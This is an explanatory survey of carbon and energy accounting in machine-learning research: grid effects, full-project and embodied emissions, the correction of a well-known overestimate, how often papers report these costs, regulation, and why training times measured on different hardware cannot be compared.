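A method can emit less carbon than a more efficient one simply because it runs on a cleaner grid. In *Position*, a 2026 conference paper that argues for routine carbon reporting, Chiu calculates that the same 1,000 GPU-hours emit about 6 kg of CO2 in Quebec and 195 kg in Australia. At those rates, a method run in Australia could use one-thirtieth of the GPU-hours of a method run in Quebec and still emit more.

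Gaps like this also appear among real models. In Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia's sample, 73 of the 95 models ran on grids powered mainly by coal, gas or oil, and the other 22 on mainly hydroelectric or nuclear grids. At the extreme, models on hydroelectric grids emitted about a hundredth as much as others that used similar amounts of energy. Many researchers have to use their institution's machines, so a ranking by carbon would partly reward them for where they live.

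One remedy is to report energy alongside carbon. Another is to normalise, which means multiplying every method's energy by the same reference carbon intensity. Chiu recommends both. Suppose method A uses 500 kWh in Quebec and method B uses 100 kWh on an average American grid:

| | Energy (kWh) | Reported emissions (kg) | Emissions on a reference grid of 0.4 kg/kWh (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, Quebec (0.03 kg/kWh) | 500 | 15 | 200 |
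| Method B, US (0.38 kg/kWh) | 100 | 38 | 40 |

Normalised emissions always rank methods in the same order as energy, so they add nothing to the comparison, but some readers find kilograms of CO2 easier to relate to. PUE also needs to be normalised because, like carbon intensity, it depends on where the method ran.

### What a single run leaves out

Most published figures cover only the electricity for the final training run, though a few developers have counted more. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list 24.7 to 50.5 tonnes for BLOOM, a language model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters. The lower figure covers the electricity for the training computations, and the higher one adds the cluster's idle power and the manufacture of its hardware.

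The fullest accounts come from the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the OLMo family of open language models. The 2025 study by Morrison and colleagues covers models of up to 13 billion parameters. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) covers Olmo 3, in its 7 and 32 billion parameter sizes. The table gives the emissions reported in both studies, in tonnes of CO2e.

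| | Earlier OLMo models (2025) | Olmo 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 312 | 647 |
| Development | 159 | 2,757 |
| Generating artificial training data | – | 675 |
| Hardware manufacture | 22 | 172 |
| Total | 493 | 4,251 |
| Share of final runs in the total | 63% | 15% |

Development means everything the team ran before the final versions, including hyperparameter searches, tests of different data mixtures and failed runs. For the earlier models, this came to 813 runs.

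The two totals are not directly comparable. The 2025 study multiplied the GPUs' measured energy by PUE. The 2026 study also multiplied by 1.74 to cover the rest of the servers and other computing equipment. Applying that factor to the earlier models would raise their total to about 840 tonnes, so emissions grew about fivefold rather than the eightfold given in the 2026 study. Meta's figure of 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3.1 is probably too low for the same reason, since it is based on the GPU's rated 700 W. The GPUs in the OLMo run drew a little over 600 W each while training, which comes to about 1,040 W when multiplied by 1.74.

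Development's share of computing grew more than the 2026 study suggests. For the earlier models, development took about 41% of the total GPU-hours and a third of the energy. The 2026 study says the share rose from about 50% to 82%, but the 50% comes from the 2025 study, which compared development with the final runs alone. Adding development to the final runs multiplied emissions by 1.5 for the earlier models and by more than 5 for Olmo 3.

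Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours in pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from a large body of text, and over 91% in each of the later stages that refine it. They also cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs make up 10% to 23% of spending on research computing at three large AI companies.

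Authors have to report their own multiplier for scaling a single-run figure up to the whole project, because it varies too much for readers to apply a standard one. It was 1.5 and 5 for the two generations of OLMo models, and about two thousand for the small project whose logs Strubell and colleagues examined.

Even a detailed account involves shortcuts. The 675-tonne figure for generating data matches what the carbon intensity of the team's Texas cluster would give, but the data was generated on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee.

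#### Hardware manufacture

Making chips and servers releases greenhouse gases before anyone switches them on. These are called embodied emissions, and the figures for them are rough. The 2025 OLMo study took an estimate of 3,700 kg for an eight-GPU server from the earlier work on BLOOM, which is 463 kg per GPU, and spread it over a four-year life:

463 kg ÷ 35,040 hours ≈ 0.013 kg per GPU-hour

The calculation assumes that the GPU is busy for every hour of those four years. If it is busy half the time, the figure for each hour of use should be doubled. The 2026 study applied the same 0.013 kg to Frontier's chips, which come from a different manufacturer.

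At this rate, manufacture accounts for only about 4% of the total in both OLMo studies. The share would be higher on a cleaner grid, so leaving out manufacture will matter more as grids get cleaner. A GPU drawing 600 W, with the 2026 study's overheads, causes about 0.42 kg of emissions per hour in Texas and about 0.04 kg in Quebec. Manufacture would be 3% of the total in Texas but about a quarter in Quebec.

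#### Later use

A model also uses energy every time someone runs it. Morrison and colleagues simulated chat requests and calculated how many would emit as much as a model's final training run. For OLMo 2 7B, whose training emitted 52 tonnes, it would take about 1 billion requests if they arrived one per second, and 21 billion if they arrived all at once and the GPU could process many together. Most research models will never get that much use, but popular products can. At Google, running models used about three-fifths of the energy for machine learning in 2019–2021, and training used the rest.

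Comparing methods by training energy alone can therefore favour one that uses more energy overall. Patterson and colleagues give the example of a model that spends 10% of its lifetime energy on training and 90% on use. A method that doubles the training energy but cuts the energy spent on use by 20% lowers the total by 8%, yet a paper that reports only training energy would show only the doubling.

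The training figure also leaves out the energy other people use to adapt a released model. Meta says in its model card that others will not have to repeat the training because the models are public. Raza and colleagues argue that each release instead leads to many adapted versions whose energy nobody counts. They estimate that adapting Llama 3 has used 0.5 to 3 times as much computing as the original training, but their inputs don't support this. The 146 documented versions they cite took between 1 and 500 GPU-hours each. Even at 500 hours each, the total would be 73,000 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the 7.7 million for the original. The estimate could only be right if there were thousands of large undocumented adaptations, which is possible for a popular model, but they have not shown it.

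#### Water

A carbon figure is also a poor guide to other kinds of environmental harm. The two clusters in the 2025 OLMo study, in Texas and Iowa, had similar carbon intensities of 0.332 and 0.352 kg per kilowatt-hour. But generating the electricity consumed an estimated 1.29 litres of water per kilowatt-hour in Texas and 3.10 litres in Iowa.

### Life-cycle assessment

Engineers have a standard method, called life-cycle assessment, for adding up a product's environmental effects from raw materials through manufacture and use to disposal. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that machine learning should adopt it.

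An assessment starts by defining a functional unit, which is the service that people want from the product, and a boundary that determines which processes count. The analysts then list the resources used and substances released within that boundary, convert them into effects such as warming or water shortage, and look for the stages that matter most. For a language model, the functional unit might be one batch of answered requests. Its cost is the sum of three parts:

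- the energy or emissions of answering the batch
- a share of the hardware's manufacture, in proportion to how much of the hardware's life the work takes up
- the cost of all experiments and training, divided by the number of batches the model will ever answer

The third part depends on how popular the model becomes. In the OLMo 2 7B simulation, answering a request emitted about 0.05 grams when requests arrived one per second. The final training run adds another 0.05 grams per request if the model answers a billion requests in its lifetime, or 0.0005 grams if it answers a hundred billion.

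This would help with decisions that shift emissions from one stage to another. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of choosing whether to fully retrain a language model or extend its life with continual training.

One objection that Fernandez and colleagues answer is that detailed accounting isn't needed because better chips and algorithms will offset the growth in AI. Patterson and colleagues predicted in 2022 that total emissions from training would level off and then shrink if everyone adopted good practices. Fernandez and colleagues reply that cheaper computing often leads people to use more of it. Individual training projects have grown. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, the best-known large model of 2020, emitted 552 tonnes, and training Llama 3.1 emitted about twenty times as much. These figures don't directly test the prediction, which was about the whole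 field.

Another objection is that one stage often accounts for most of the footprint, so measuring that stage is enough. Fernandez and colleagues accept that this can be true. Most of the footprint comes from use for the most popular commercial models, and from experiments and training for most academic ones. But developers may not know in advance which case applies to them.

The most serious difficulty is missing data. Companies rarely publish how many requests a model answers, and there is no agreed rule for dividing the hardware's embodied emissions among its users. Sources disagree about whether GPU makers publish manufacturing data. Fernandez and colleagues cite recent disclosures by NVIDIA, while the Olmo 3 study, from the same year, states that GPU makers do not disclose this information. Analysts can fill gaps with industry averages, but the result may then depend more on the averages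 than on the model.

A life-cycle assessment seems worthwhile for a company deciding how to build and run a widely used model, but it is probably excessive for a paper that compares two ways of training the same network. Emissions from hardware manufacture per GPU-hour and from later use of the model will be nearly the same for both methods, so the energy used by all the runs, including tuning, captures most of the difference between them.

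### How an outside estimate went wrong

When developers publish nothing, others have to estimate. The best-known failure is Strubell and colleagues' 284 tonnes for Google's architecture search. Patterson and colleagues, who cut it to 3.2 tonnes, traced the gap to the following causes:

| Change to the estimate | Reduction factor | Result (tonnes CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | – | 284 |
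| The search tested a smaller model than Strubell and colleagues assumed | 2.3 | 122 |
| It used batches of 4,096 instead of 32,768 | 8 | 15.2 |
| It ran on TPU v2 chips instead of P100 GPUs | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Google's data centre had a PUE of 1.10 instead of 1.58 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The grid made almost no difference, since the carbon intensity in Georgia, where the search ran, was close to the national average.

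The first two corrections concern what the search computed. To save time, Google's researchers had compared candidate designs on a small version of the task and trained only the best at full size. Strubell and colleagues assumed that every candidate was trained at full size. Patterson and colleagues, who included the researchers behind the search, admit that the necessary details were scattered across the original paper on the search.

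The last two corrections change the question being answered. Strubell and colleagues had asked what the search would emit on common GPUs in an average American data centre, and the right answer to that is about 15 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues asked what it emitted at Google. The original estimate was therefore too high by a factor of about 19, and the last two corrections account for the rest of the factor of 88.

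Most of Patterson's team worked at Google, which had an interest in a low figure and held data that nobody else could see. But the factor of 19 comes from published papers, and any reader can redo the arithmetic. Only the remaining factor of about 5 relies on Google's own measurements of running time, power and PUE. A reader who rejects all of those measurements would still get 15 tonnes rather than 284. Patterson and colleagues thank Strubell for suggestions on their paper.

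At least one error in the original estimate made it too low. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each P100 and its share of the server drew 189 W. Patterson and colleagues measured 296 W for Transformer (Big) on the same type of GPU, though their measurement covered more of the equipment. They suspect that Strubell and colleagues' software read the power too rarely.

Some news articles still repeat the estimate despite its correction. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, which Strubell co-wrote, trace its spread to a widely shared tweet comparing the search to the lifetime emissions of five cars. They found that 9% of 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use still gave the five-car figure for training a language model. That figure was far too high for ordinary training in 2019, but it is too low for today's largest models. Training the Llama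 3.1 family emitted about 40 times as much.

Outside estimates can work better when developers disclose more. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) compared its own figures for several models with estimates from two online calculators. The ML Emissions Calculator's estimates were 0.53 to 1.64 times the paper's figures, and Green Algorithms' were 0.91 to 2.42 times. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates training emissions for models on a large public website, tested its method by treating known details as missing. For models with some details missing, 90% of the estimates changed by a factor of at most about 1.2, and for those with very little information, by at most about 2. But this kind of test can't reveal a mistake like the one in 2019, when the missing detail was what the researchers had actually run.

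## How many papers report these costs, and should they have to?

Roughly half of the papers at large machine-learning conferences give some detail of the computing they used, but far fewer give energy or carbon. The three main counts sort papers in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare:

| Count | Papers | Computing details | Energy | Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | 100 from NeurIPS 2019 | 46% hardware, 45% running time, 17% amount of computation | 1% | 0% |
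| Chiu | 1,000 from ICML 2025 | 57.3% | 9.0% | 5.9% |
| McGinness and colleagues | All 5,285 from NeurIPS 2025 | About 40% | Not counted | About 1% (any environmental impact) |

### Has reporting grown?

Chiu compares the first two rows and concludes that the share of papers with compute details rose from 17% to 57.3%, but 17% is probably the wrong baseline. Henderson and colleagues used it for papers that gave a measure of computation, such as GPU-hours, operation counts or parameter counts, and counted hardware and running time separately. Chiu calls the 2025 category "compute metadata", which would normally include the type of chip. If it does, the 2019 figure for comparison is at least 46%. A sample of 100 papers also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so part of the remaining rise could be chance.

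McGinness and colleagues found only about 40% in 2025. Their total includes papers without experiments, which Henderson and colleagues replaced with other papers, so the two NeurIPS figures aren't directly comparable either. It is unclear whether reporting computing details has become much more common since 2019.

Energy and carbon reporting has grown from almost nothing. Chiu's figures are 9.0% for energy and 5.9% for carbon, clearly above the 1% and 0% from 2019, even allowing for that year's small sample. The 5.9% may be too high, though. McGinness and colleagues found that only about 1% of papers considered their carbon footprint or any other environmental impact, which sounds like an easier test to pass.

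Chiu's own numbers also suggest an overcount. Of the 1,000 papers, 59 had carbon data, but at most 18 had carbon, energy and compute details together. So at least 41 had carbon data but lacked energy or compute details, even though calculating carbon requires an energy figure. Some authors may have used an online calculator and reported only the result, but counting papers that merely mentioned carbon emissions would produce the same pattern.

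The 1% figure could also be wrong, because a language model read the papers. McGinness and colleagues tried eight models on 200 papers and chose the smallest of the five that agreed with one another on at least 90% of answers, but models can agree and still be wrong. The true share of papers reporting carbon is probably between 1% and 6%.

Chiu's headline claim is "Only 1.8% of ICML 2025 papers report their carbon footprint." Later in the same slides, however, 1.8% is the share of papers with all three kinds of data, and the chart puts that share at 1.4%. Chiu's figure for papers reporting carbon is 5.9%, so that is the one to cite for carbon.

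Knowing the hardware is often not enough to estimate energy. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of language-research papers, manually checked 240 papers that reported using GPUs. Only 92 of them (38.3%) gave any indication of how much computing they used, and they had no standard format for reporting it. Readers can't make even a static estimate for the rest.

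Asking authors afterwards rarely recovers the missing information. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia picked 500 papers from 2012 to 2021 and asked each first author where the model was trained, on what hardware and for how long. They got enough information for 77 papers, or 15.4%. The 95 models in those papers used from about 10 kWh to more than 10,000 kWh each, too wide a range to assume a typical figure for a paper that reports nothing. The sample may not represent the field well, since it depends on who kept records and replied. Half of the models were trained in the United States, and none in Africa or South America.

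### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS requires a checklist with each paper. One question, as it appears in the completed checklist of *Metag* (2026), is whether the paper gives enough information on processors, memory and running time for others to reproduce each experiment. Under the question's guidelines, authors should also give the compute for each run, estimate the total, and disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the paper reports, for example in failed experiments.

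An author who followed all of this would give readers nearly everything they need for a static energy estimate. But the checklist answer can be as short as "Yes" with a pointer to an appendix, as it is in *Metag*. The guidelines also don't define a unit for "amount of compute", so one author can give GPU-hours and another operations.

ICML asks whether authors included the amount of compute and the type of resources, according to a comparison of conference rules in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025). Neither ICML's question nor that of the other conference in the comparison mentions energy or carbon. The comparison also found that neither conference's instructions to reviewers specifically mention compute, which may help explain why so many papers leave it out.

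CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, went further in 2026 with a separate Compute Reporting Form. Every submission had to include one, but only the sections on hardware and verification were compulsory. The optional sections covered:

- the compute needed to train and evaluate the final model and its strongest baseline
- the compute for the whole project, including failed attempts
- anonymised training logs

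The organisers estimated that the compulsory part would take about five minutes and the first optional section another 10 to 15. They offered awards for fuller reporting, based partly on compute per unit of improvement within each type of task. The author guidelines mention estimating environmental impact as one use of the data, but they don't list energy among the items to report.

CVPR kept the forms from reviewers and promised to delete the link between form and paper six months after the conference. That protects authors who used a lot of computing, or very little. But the form adds nothing to the paper, so it doesn't help a reader compare two methods. The forms will mainly produce statistics about the field, and CVPR promised in its 2026 programme to publish a full report on them after the conference.

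### Law and standards

Legal reporting requirements apply mainly to companies that release models, rather than to researchers who publish papers. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to document each model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A provider that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. Regulators can ask for the documentation, but the provider doesn't have to publish it. The Act exempts openly released models from this duty unless they pose "systemic risk", and it doesn't apply to models developed solely for scientific research.

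The phrase "energy consumption of the model" doesn't specify whether to count failed runs, the data centre's overheads or later use. The Act lets the European Commission set a measurement method. Without one, two providers could train identical models and document very different figures.

Technical standards could supply the missing definitions. Spain's UNE 0086:2025, the international ISO/IEC TR 20226 and France's AFNOR Spec 2314 all cover AI's environmental impact, but they are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The ISO/IEC document is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements. The United Nations telecommunications agency found that accounts of AI's climate impact rely heavily on estimates and often overlook supply chains and hardware manufacture (ITU, 2025). It called for standard metrics so that people can compare studies.

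Research funders may have more influence on ordinary papers. Bhogal (2026), in a talk on the Green Algorithms project, said that funders now require environmental impact reports but journals lack clear guidelines for them. The project's answer is GreenMetaData, a machine-readable file format that records emissions and the method used to calculate them. If authors attached these files, counting the papers that report carbon would no longer depend on keyword searches or language models.

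### Proposals for fuller reporting

Chiu wants papers to report five things:

1. total energy, in kilowatt-hours
2. carbon emissions, in kilograms of CO2e
3. the carbon intensity of the grid
4. the PUE of the data centre
5. the country or cloud region where the computing took place

These figures overlap, since energy multiplied by carbon intensity gives emissions, and the region largely determines the intensity. This lets readers check the arithmetic or redo it for another grid. But the list omits the type and number of chips and the hours, which anyone repeating the work needs. It also leaves unclear whether "total energy" includes PUE or covers every experiment.

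Conferences would first add optional fields to their submission forms, then publish combined statistics, and finally expect full reporting for large runs. CVPR's form is close to the first two stages, but it covers computing rather than carbon. Chiu's slides give no threshold for a large run. A threshold of 1,000 kWh would exempt many of the models that Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia studied, while one of 10 kWh would include nearly all of them.

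McGinness and colleagues would skip the gradual approach and make every paper state the CO2 emitted by its methods and experiments. They put their own total, 2.49 kg, directly under the abstract. They also propose a standard measure of training efficiency, k, which comes from fitting a curve to a model's accuracy during training:

A = A_max × (1 − e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t is the cost so far, A is the accuracy at that point, A_max is the accuracy the model would eventually reach, and t₀ shifts the curve to fit the early part of training. A larger k means the model approaches A_max at a lower cost. Starting from t₀, it reaches 90% of A_max after a cost of about 2.3/k, so doubling k halves that cost.

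An earlier formula calculated a score from the final accuracy and cost alone, which tended to reward models that had stopped training too soon. Fitting the ceiling separately reduces this problem. But k measures progress towards each model's own ceiling, so a poor model that quickly stops improving can score well, and readers need to see A_max alongside k. If authors measure t in grams of CO2, as the team's software does, k also depends on the electricity grid. Measuring t in joules would avoid this. So far, McGinness and colleagues have tested the idea on only six models and three small tasks.

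Their other proposal is to give credit for the "Smallest Model that Achieves the Job". Researchers would find the most accurate model, keep every model that trails it by no more than the two models' combined uncertainty, and choose the one that uses the fewest resources. Under this rule, a worse experiment makes a less accurate model easier to justify. Suppose a model that uses fewer resources trails the best one by 3 percentage points. If each accuracy is uncertain by 1 point, the allowed gap is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 points and the model fails. If a smaller test set raises both uncertainties to 3 points, the allowed gap is 4.2 points and the model passes. A conference adopting this rule would therefore also need to set a minimum standard for the test.

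Other proposals cover more than energy and carbon. Mozafari (2026), in the medical journal *JMIR AI*, proposes a minimum set of data to report, including water use and hardware assumptions, and provides a calculator to produce it. *Green Recommender Systems* (2025) provides a checklist that also includes questions about whether authors bought carbon offsets, whether scaled-down experiments would have been enough, and what benefits justify the environmental impact. Asking about scaled-down experiments could change how researchers plan their work. Authors are more likely to answer the question about benefits with stock phrases, because almost any author can describe a possible benefit and no reviewer can check it.

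In *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2026) treat reporting as part of a larger programme called CARAML (Climate and Resource Aware Machine Learning). They argue that work on efficiency often ignores who has access to computing, and that efforts to widen access often ignore emissions. They make recommendations for everyone from individual researchers to governments, including disclosure and a cap on carbon. Unlike disclosure, a cap would limit emissions directly, but it would require reliable totals, which most papers don't yet provide.

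### Objections to a requirement

Some researchers doubt that the measurements are accurate enough to be worth requiring. Chiu replies that free tools come within 20% to 30% of the true figure, and that even rough data can reveal tenfold differences. An error of 30% hardly matters when differences are as large as those in Chiu's slides, where the highest training emissions are more than 10,000 times the lowest. But the reply is weak for a paper claiming that its method saves 15%, because that saving is smaller than the error.

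Patterson and colleagues add that the alternative to imperfect reporting is guesswork, and say that outside estimates for papers that omitted emissions have been wrong by factors of 100 to 100,000. Both ends of that range appear to come from the same 2019 architecture search, so they don't show how large the usual error is. Still, an author's own measurement is likely to be more accurate than an outsider's estimate made years later.

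The burden on small groups is partly time. Trackers are easy to add, and filling in a form takes minutes by CVPR's estimates. Recovering the figures later is much harder, so a conference would need to announce a requirement well before authors start their experiments. In a clarification three weeks before the deadline for supplementary materials, CVPR acknowledged that some authors might not have time to gather detailed data, and it kept most of the form optional.

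A harder problem, which McGinness and colleagues accept, is that judging research by its CO2 could unfairly penalise people in countries with high-carbon grids, or people with older, less efficient chips. Chiu's remedy is to calculate emissions as if everyone used the same reference grid. This removes the disadvantage of a high-carbon grid, but a university that owns only older GPUs would still look wasteful beside one with newer chips.

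Some supporters of reporting favour it partly because it would press researchers to move to better hardware. Patterson and colleagues hoped in 2021 that competition on carbon would shift demand to the most efficient data centres and chips. Most of them worked for Google, which rents out both. Researchers who can choose where to run their jobs might switch, but those who can't would get worse numbers. For this reason, Henderson and colleagues wanted papers to use impact statements only to raise awareness. Conferences could also follow COLM, a conference on language models, which asks reviewers to bear in mind that most researchers lack large-scale computing.

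A third objection is that research runs account for too small a share of emissions to justify a rule for every paper. The available figures mostly support this. All machine learning, including commercial products, used less than 15% of Google's energy in 2019–2021, and about two-fifths of that went to training. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality* (2026) estimates that research using ImageNet-1K, probably the best-known image dataset, has emitted at least 2,589 tonnes of CO2e through training and storage. That estimate is less than a quarter of the emissions from training the Llama 3.1 family.

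Conference travel may emit more than most of the experiments presented there. Henderson and colleagues estimated that trips to ten AI and robotics conferences in 2019 emitted about 34,400 tonnes, or roughly 0.8 tonnes per participant. The experiments in their own paper emitted 8 kg, about a hundredth of one participant's travel. If the goal is to account for emissions, requiring reports only for large training runs would cover most of the emissions from experiments and exempt most authors.

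Chiu's main argument for reporting, however, is scientific completeness. A paper that calls its method efficient makes a claim about the resources the method uses, and readers need evidence for that claim whether the run emitted 8 kg or 800 tonnes. This argument is convincing, but it applies only to papers that make such claims. It is also a stronger argument for reporting energy and hardware than for reporting carbon, because readers can learn little about a method from its carbon emissions.

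The last objection is that more efficient training may increase total energy use, which economists call a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when the extra use outweighs the saving. Patterson and colleagues point out that machine learning's share of Google's energy held steady for three years, but a steady share of a growing total still means growth. The objection weakens the claim that reporting will reduce emissions, but not the case for reporting, because nobody can detect a rebound without totals. A figure for a single run isn't enough, since a team could halve the energy of each run, launch three times as many, and report an improvement.

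There is little evidence that reporting reduces emissions from research. McGinness and colleagues compare it to keeping a food diary, which can lead people to eat better, but they don't test whether reporting carbon has a similar effect. Incentives can at least increase disclosure. Henderson and colleagues cite the journal *Psychological Science*, where the share of articles reporting open data rose from 3% to 39% in the year after it introduced badges for the practice.

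The case for a single rule for every paper is therefore weak, but narrower rules seem justified. All papers with experiments could state which chips they used, how many and for how many hours, which NeurIPS already largely asks for. Papers that claim a saving could be required to report measured energy for both the new method and the baseline, and reviewers could reject the claim if those measurements are missing. Large projects could report total energy and emissions, including those from failed runs.

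## Why can training times measured on different machines not be compared?

Training time depends on both the method and the machine. Readers cannot convert times from one machine to another with a single factor, because a faster machine does not speed up every method equally. A new chip may run one method four times as fast as an old chip and another only one and a half times as fast, so the ranking of two methods can change with the hardware.

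Even when models rank the same on both machines, the gap between them can change, as it did when Patterson and colleagues moved their two translation models from P100s to TPUs.

Apart from the method, running time depends on:

- the chip's arithmetic speed, or how many operations it can do per second
- its memory bandwidth, or how many bytes per second it can move to and from its main memory
- the numerical precision, since shorter numbers are quicker to move and many chips have special circuits for them
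- the batch size, because small batches can leave much of the chip unused
- data loading, if the disk or CPU can't prepare examples as fast as the chip processes them
- the versions of the driver and the software libraries
- the quality of the code, such as whether it combines many small operations into a few large ones
- other jobs on the machine, which compete for the processor, memory and disk

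### Two limits on speed

A simple model explains how a ranking can reverse. A chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so each training step takes as long as the slower of the two:

Step time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak speed) and (bytes moved ÷ bandwidth)

In an invented example, method P needs 200 trillion operations (TFLOP) and moves 1 terabyte (TB) of data per step, while method Q needs 50 TFLOP and moves 2.4 TB. An older chip can perform 100 TFLOP and move 2 TB per second, and a newer one can perform 400 TFLOP and move 3 TB per second.

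| Chip | Method | Arithmetic (s) | Data movement (s) | Step time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | P | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Older | Q | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Newer | P | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Newer | Q | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Q is faster than P on the older chip but slower on the newer one, although it needs a quarter as many operations as P on both. Arithmetic speed limits P on both chips, so P runs four times as fast on the newer chip, which has four times the peak speed. Data movement limits Q, so Q runs only 1.5 times as fast on the newer chip, which has 1.5 times the bandwidth.

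The two methods take the same time on a chip that can do about 83 operations for each byte it can move, because 200 ÷ peak speed then equals 2.4 ÷ bandwidth. The older chip can do 50 operations per byte and the newer one 133.

Suppose one paper reports that P takes 2.0 seconds on the older chip, and another reports that Q takes 0.8 seconds on the newer one. Q appears 2.5 times as fast, but P is faster than Q on the newer chip. Adjusting for peak speed doesn't fix the comparison. Q takes 1.2 seconds on the older chip, and dividing that by four, the ratio of the chips' peak speeds, predicts 0.3 seconds on the newer one instead of the actual 0.8.

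*FlashAttention* (2022) presents a faster way to compute attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. The method does more arithmetic than the standard one because it recalculates some intermediate results instead of storing them, but it runs much faster because it uses the chip's main memory far less.

The size of the speed-up depends on the workload. *TaxBreak* (Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) timed FlashAttention-2, the successor to FlashAttention, on a small language model running on an H200 GPU. The test measured the time to run a trained model, not to train one. With eight texts of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) each, FlashAttention-2 cut the time from 304 to 96 milliseconds. With one text of 512 tokens, it cut the time from 19.5 to 18.1 milliseconds. A paper could therefore report a speed-up of 3.2 times or 1.08 times for the same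 method on the same chip.

### The cost of the software

The two-limit model assumes that the GPU always has work to do. But the CPU has to send each operation to the GPU, and common research software sends them one at a time. On an H100, Vellaisamy and colleagues found that launching even an empty operation took about 4.7 microseconds. If the GPU finishes each operation before the CPU can send the next, it sits idle, and the running time depends mainly on the number of operations rather than their size.

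*The Framework Tax* (Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) named this overhead after frameworks such as PyTorch, the software researchers use to write their models. On an RTX 8000 GPU, BERT took 13.6 milliseconds to process one text of 128 tokens. It took about the same time, roughly 13.4 milliseconds, with four texts at once, with a text four times as long, or with layers twice as wide.

Under these conditions, doing less arithmetic doesn't save time. The Funnel Transformer, a variant of BERT that shortens its internal representation of the text as it goes, needs 42% fewer multiply-and-add operations for similar accuracy. It trains 33% faster than BERT, but Fernandez and colleagues found that it runs more slowly once trained, because the shortening adds extra steps for the CPU to send. Better hardware may not help either. BERT took longer to process a single example on an A100 than on the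 older V100, although the A100's peak speed is 2.75 times as high.

*The Framework Tax* tests models that are already trained, and the overhead usually matters less during training. Training batches are larger, so each operation keeps the GPU busy for longer. This probably explains why the Funnel Transformer's savings did appear in training. A small network trained in small batches on a fast GPU could still lose a lot of time to the overhead.

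Later work has confirmed the effect on newer chips and found cases where it is worse. Vellaisamy and colleagues tested mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of their sub-networks. One, OLMoE, took 11.7 times as long to process a 512-token text as an ordinary model with a similar number of active parameters. The CPU launched 13,741 operations for OLMoE and 850 for the ordinary model.

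Larger batches don't always solve the problem. In the 2023 tests, the choice of framework made little difference at batch sizes above 16. But when another mixture-of-experts model generated text for 16 short prompts at once, the GPU was still idle 73% of the time.

The CPU also affects how long a run takes, so a paper that names only the GPU leaves out part of what determined its times. Vellaisamy and colleagues compared two machines with GPUs of the same generation. The one with the faster CPU had 10% to 29% less overhead and finished up to 14% sooner, even though its GPU ran at a lower clock speed. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) reports further delays on machines with several GPUs, where the CPU must prepare text and coordinate the GPUs.

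Changing the software can produce a larger speed-up than the method under test. A common way to speed up a language model is to store its parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 and run it with vLLM, a program built for speed. In *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate*, Han and Qu (2026) found a 10.62-fold gain from this in a simple before-and-after comparison, but a 2.58-fold gain when both versions chose words in the same way and ran under matched conditions.

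They then added an intermediate version that used vLLM but kept the 16-bit parameters. This separated the gain into two factors:

2.58 ≈ 1.90 (switching to vLLM) × 1.36 (4-bit parameters and the code written for them)

Attributing the whole factor of 10.62 to 4-bit storage would therefore overstate the effect of that storage nearly eightfold. The exact factors apply only to the server tested, but any study that changes both the software and the method needs a similar intermediate version.

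### Operation and parameter counts

Authors could avoid these problems by reporting a measure that doesn't depend on the machine, such as the number of operations or parameters. But *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) showed that these counts often disagree with running speed and with each other.

"The Efficiency Misnomer" compares a standard Transformer with two other designs of language model on 64 TPU v3 chips. The Universal Transformer reuses the same parameters in every layer, so it looks efficient by parameter count but needs a lot of computation. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, has a huge number of parameters but uses only a small share of them for any one token. It compares badly with a standard Transformer of the same parameter count, but well with one that needs the same number of operations or runs at the same speed. An author could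 therefore make either design look better or worse by choosing which measure to report.

Parameter counts can mislead even within one design. The Vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes each patch as a unit, so larger patches mean fewer units. Dehghani and colleagues give these figures for one size of the model:

| Patch width (pixels) | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | Time per image (ms) |
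|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86.5 | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| 16 | 86.6 | 17.63 | 1.30 |
| 32 | 88.2 | 4.42 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

From the top row to the bottom, the parameter count rises by 10% while the time falls by a factor of 65. The operation count matches the change in time much more closely here, falling by a factor of 84.

Operation counts are a less reliable guide to speed and energy use when models differ in design. EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers, has some of the best accuracies for a given number of operations or parameters, but Swin Transformers are more accurate than EfficientNets that run at the same speed on a V100 GPU. An automated search for designs with few operations produced EfficientNet, and the resulting models are slow for the number of operations they need.

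A network's shape also affects its speed. A Vision Transformer with 48 layers clearly beat a wider, shallower one with about the same number of operations and parameters, but its advantage was no longer clear when the two were compared by speed. A chip can do the calculations within a layer in parallel, but it has to work through the layers one after another.

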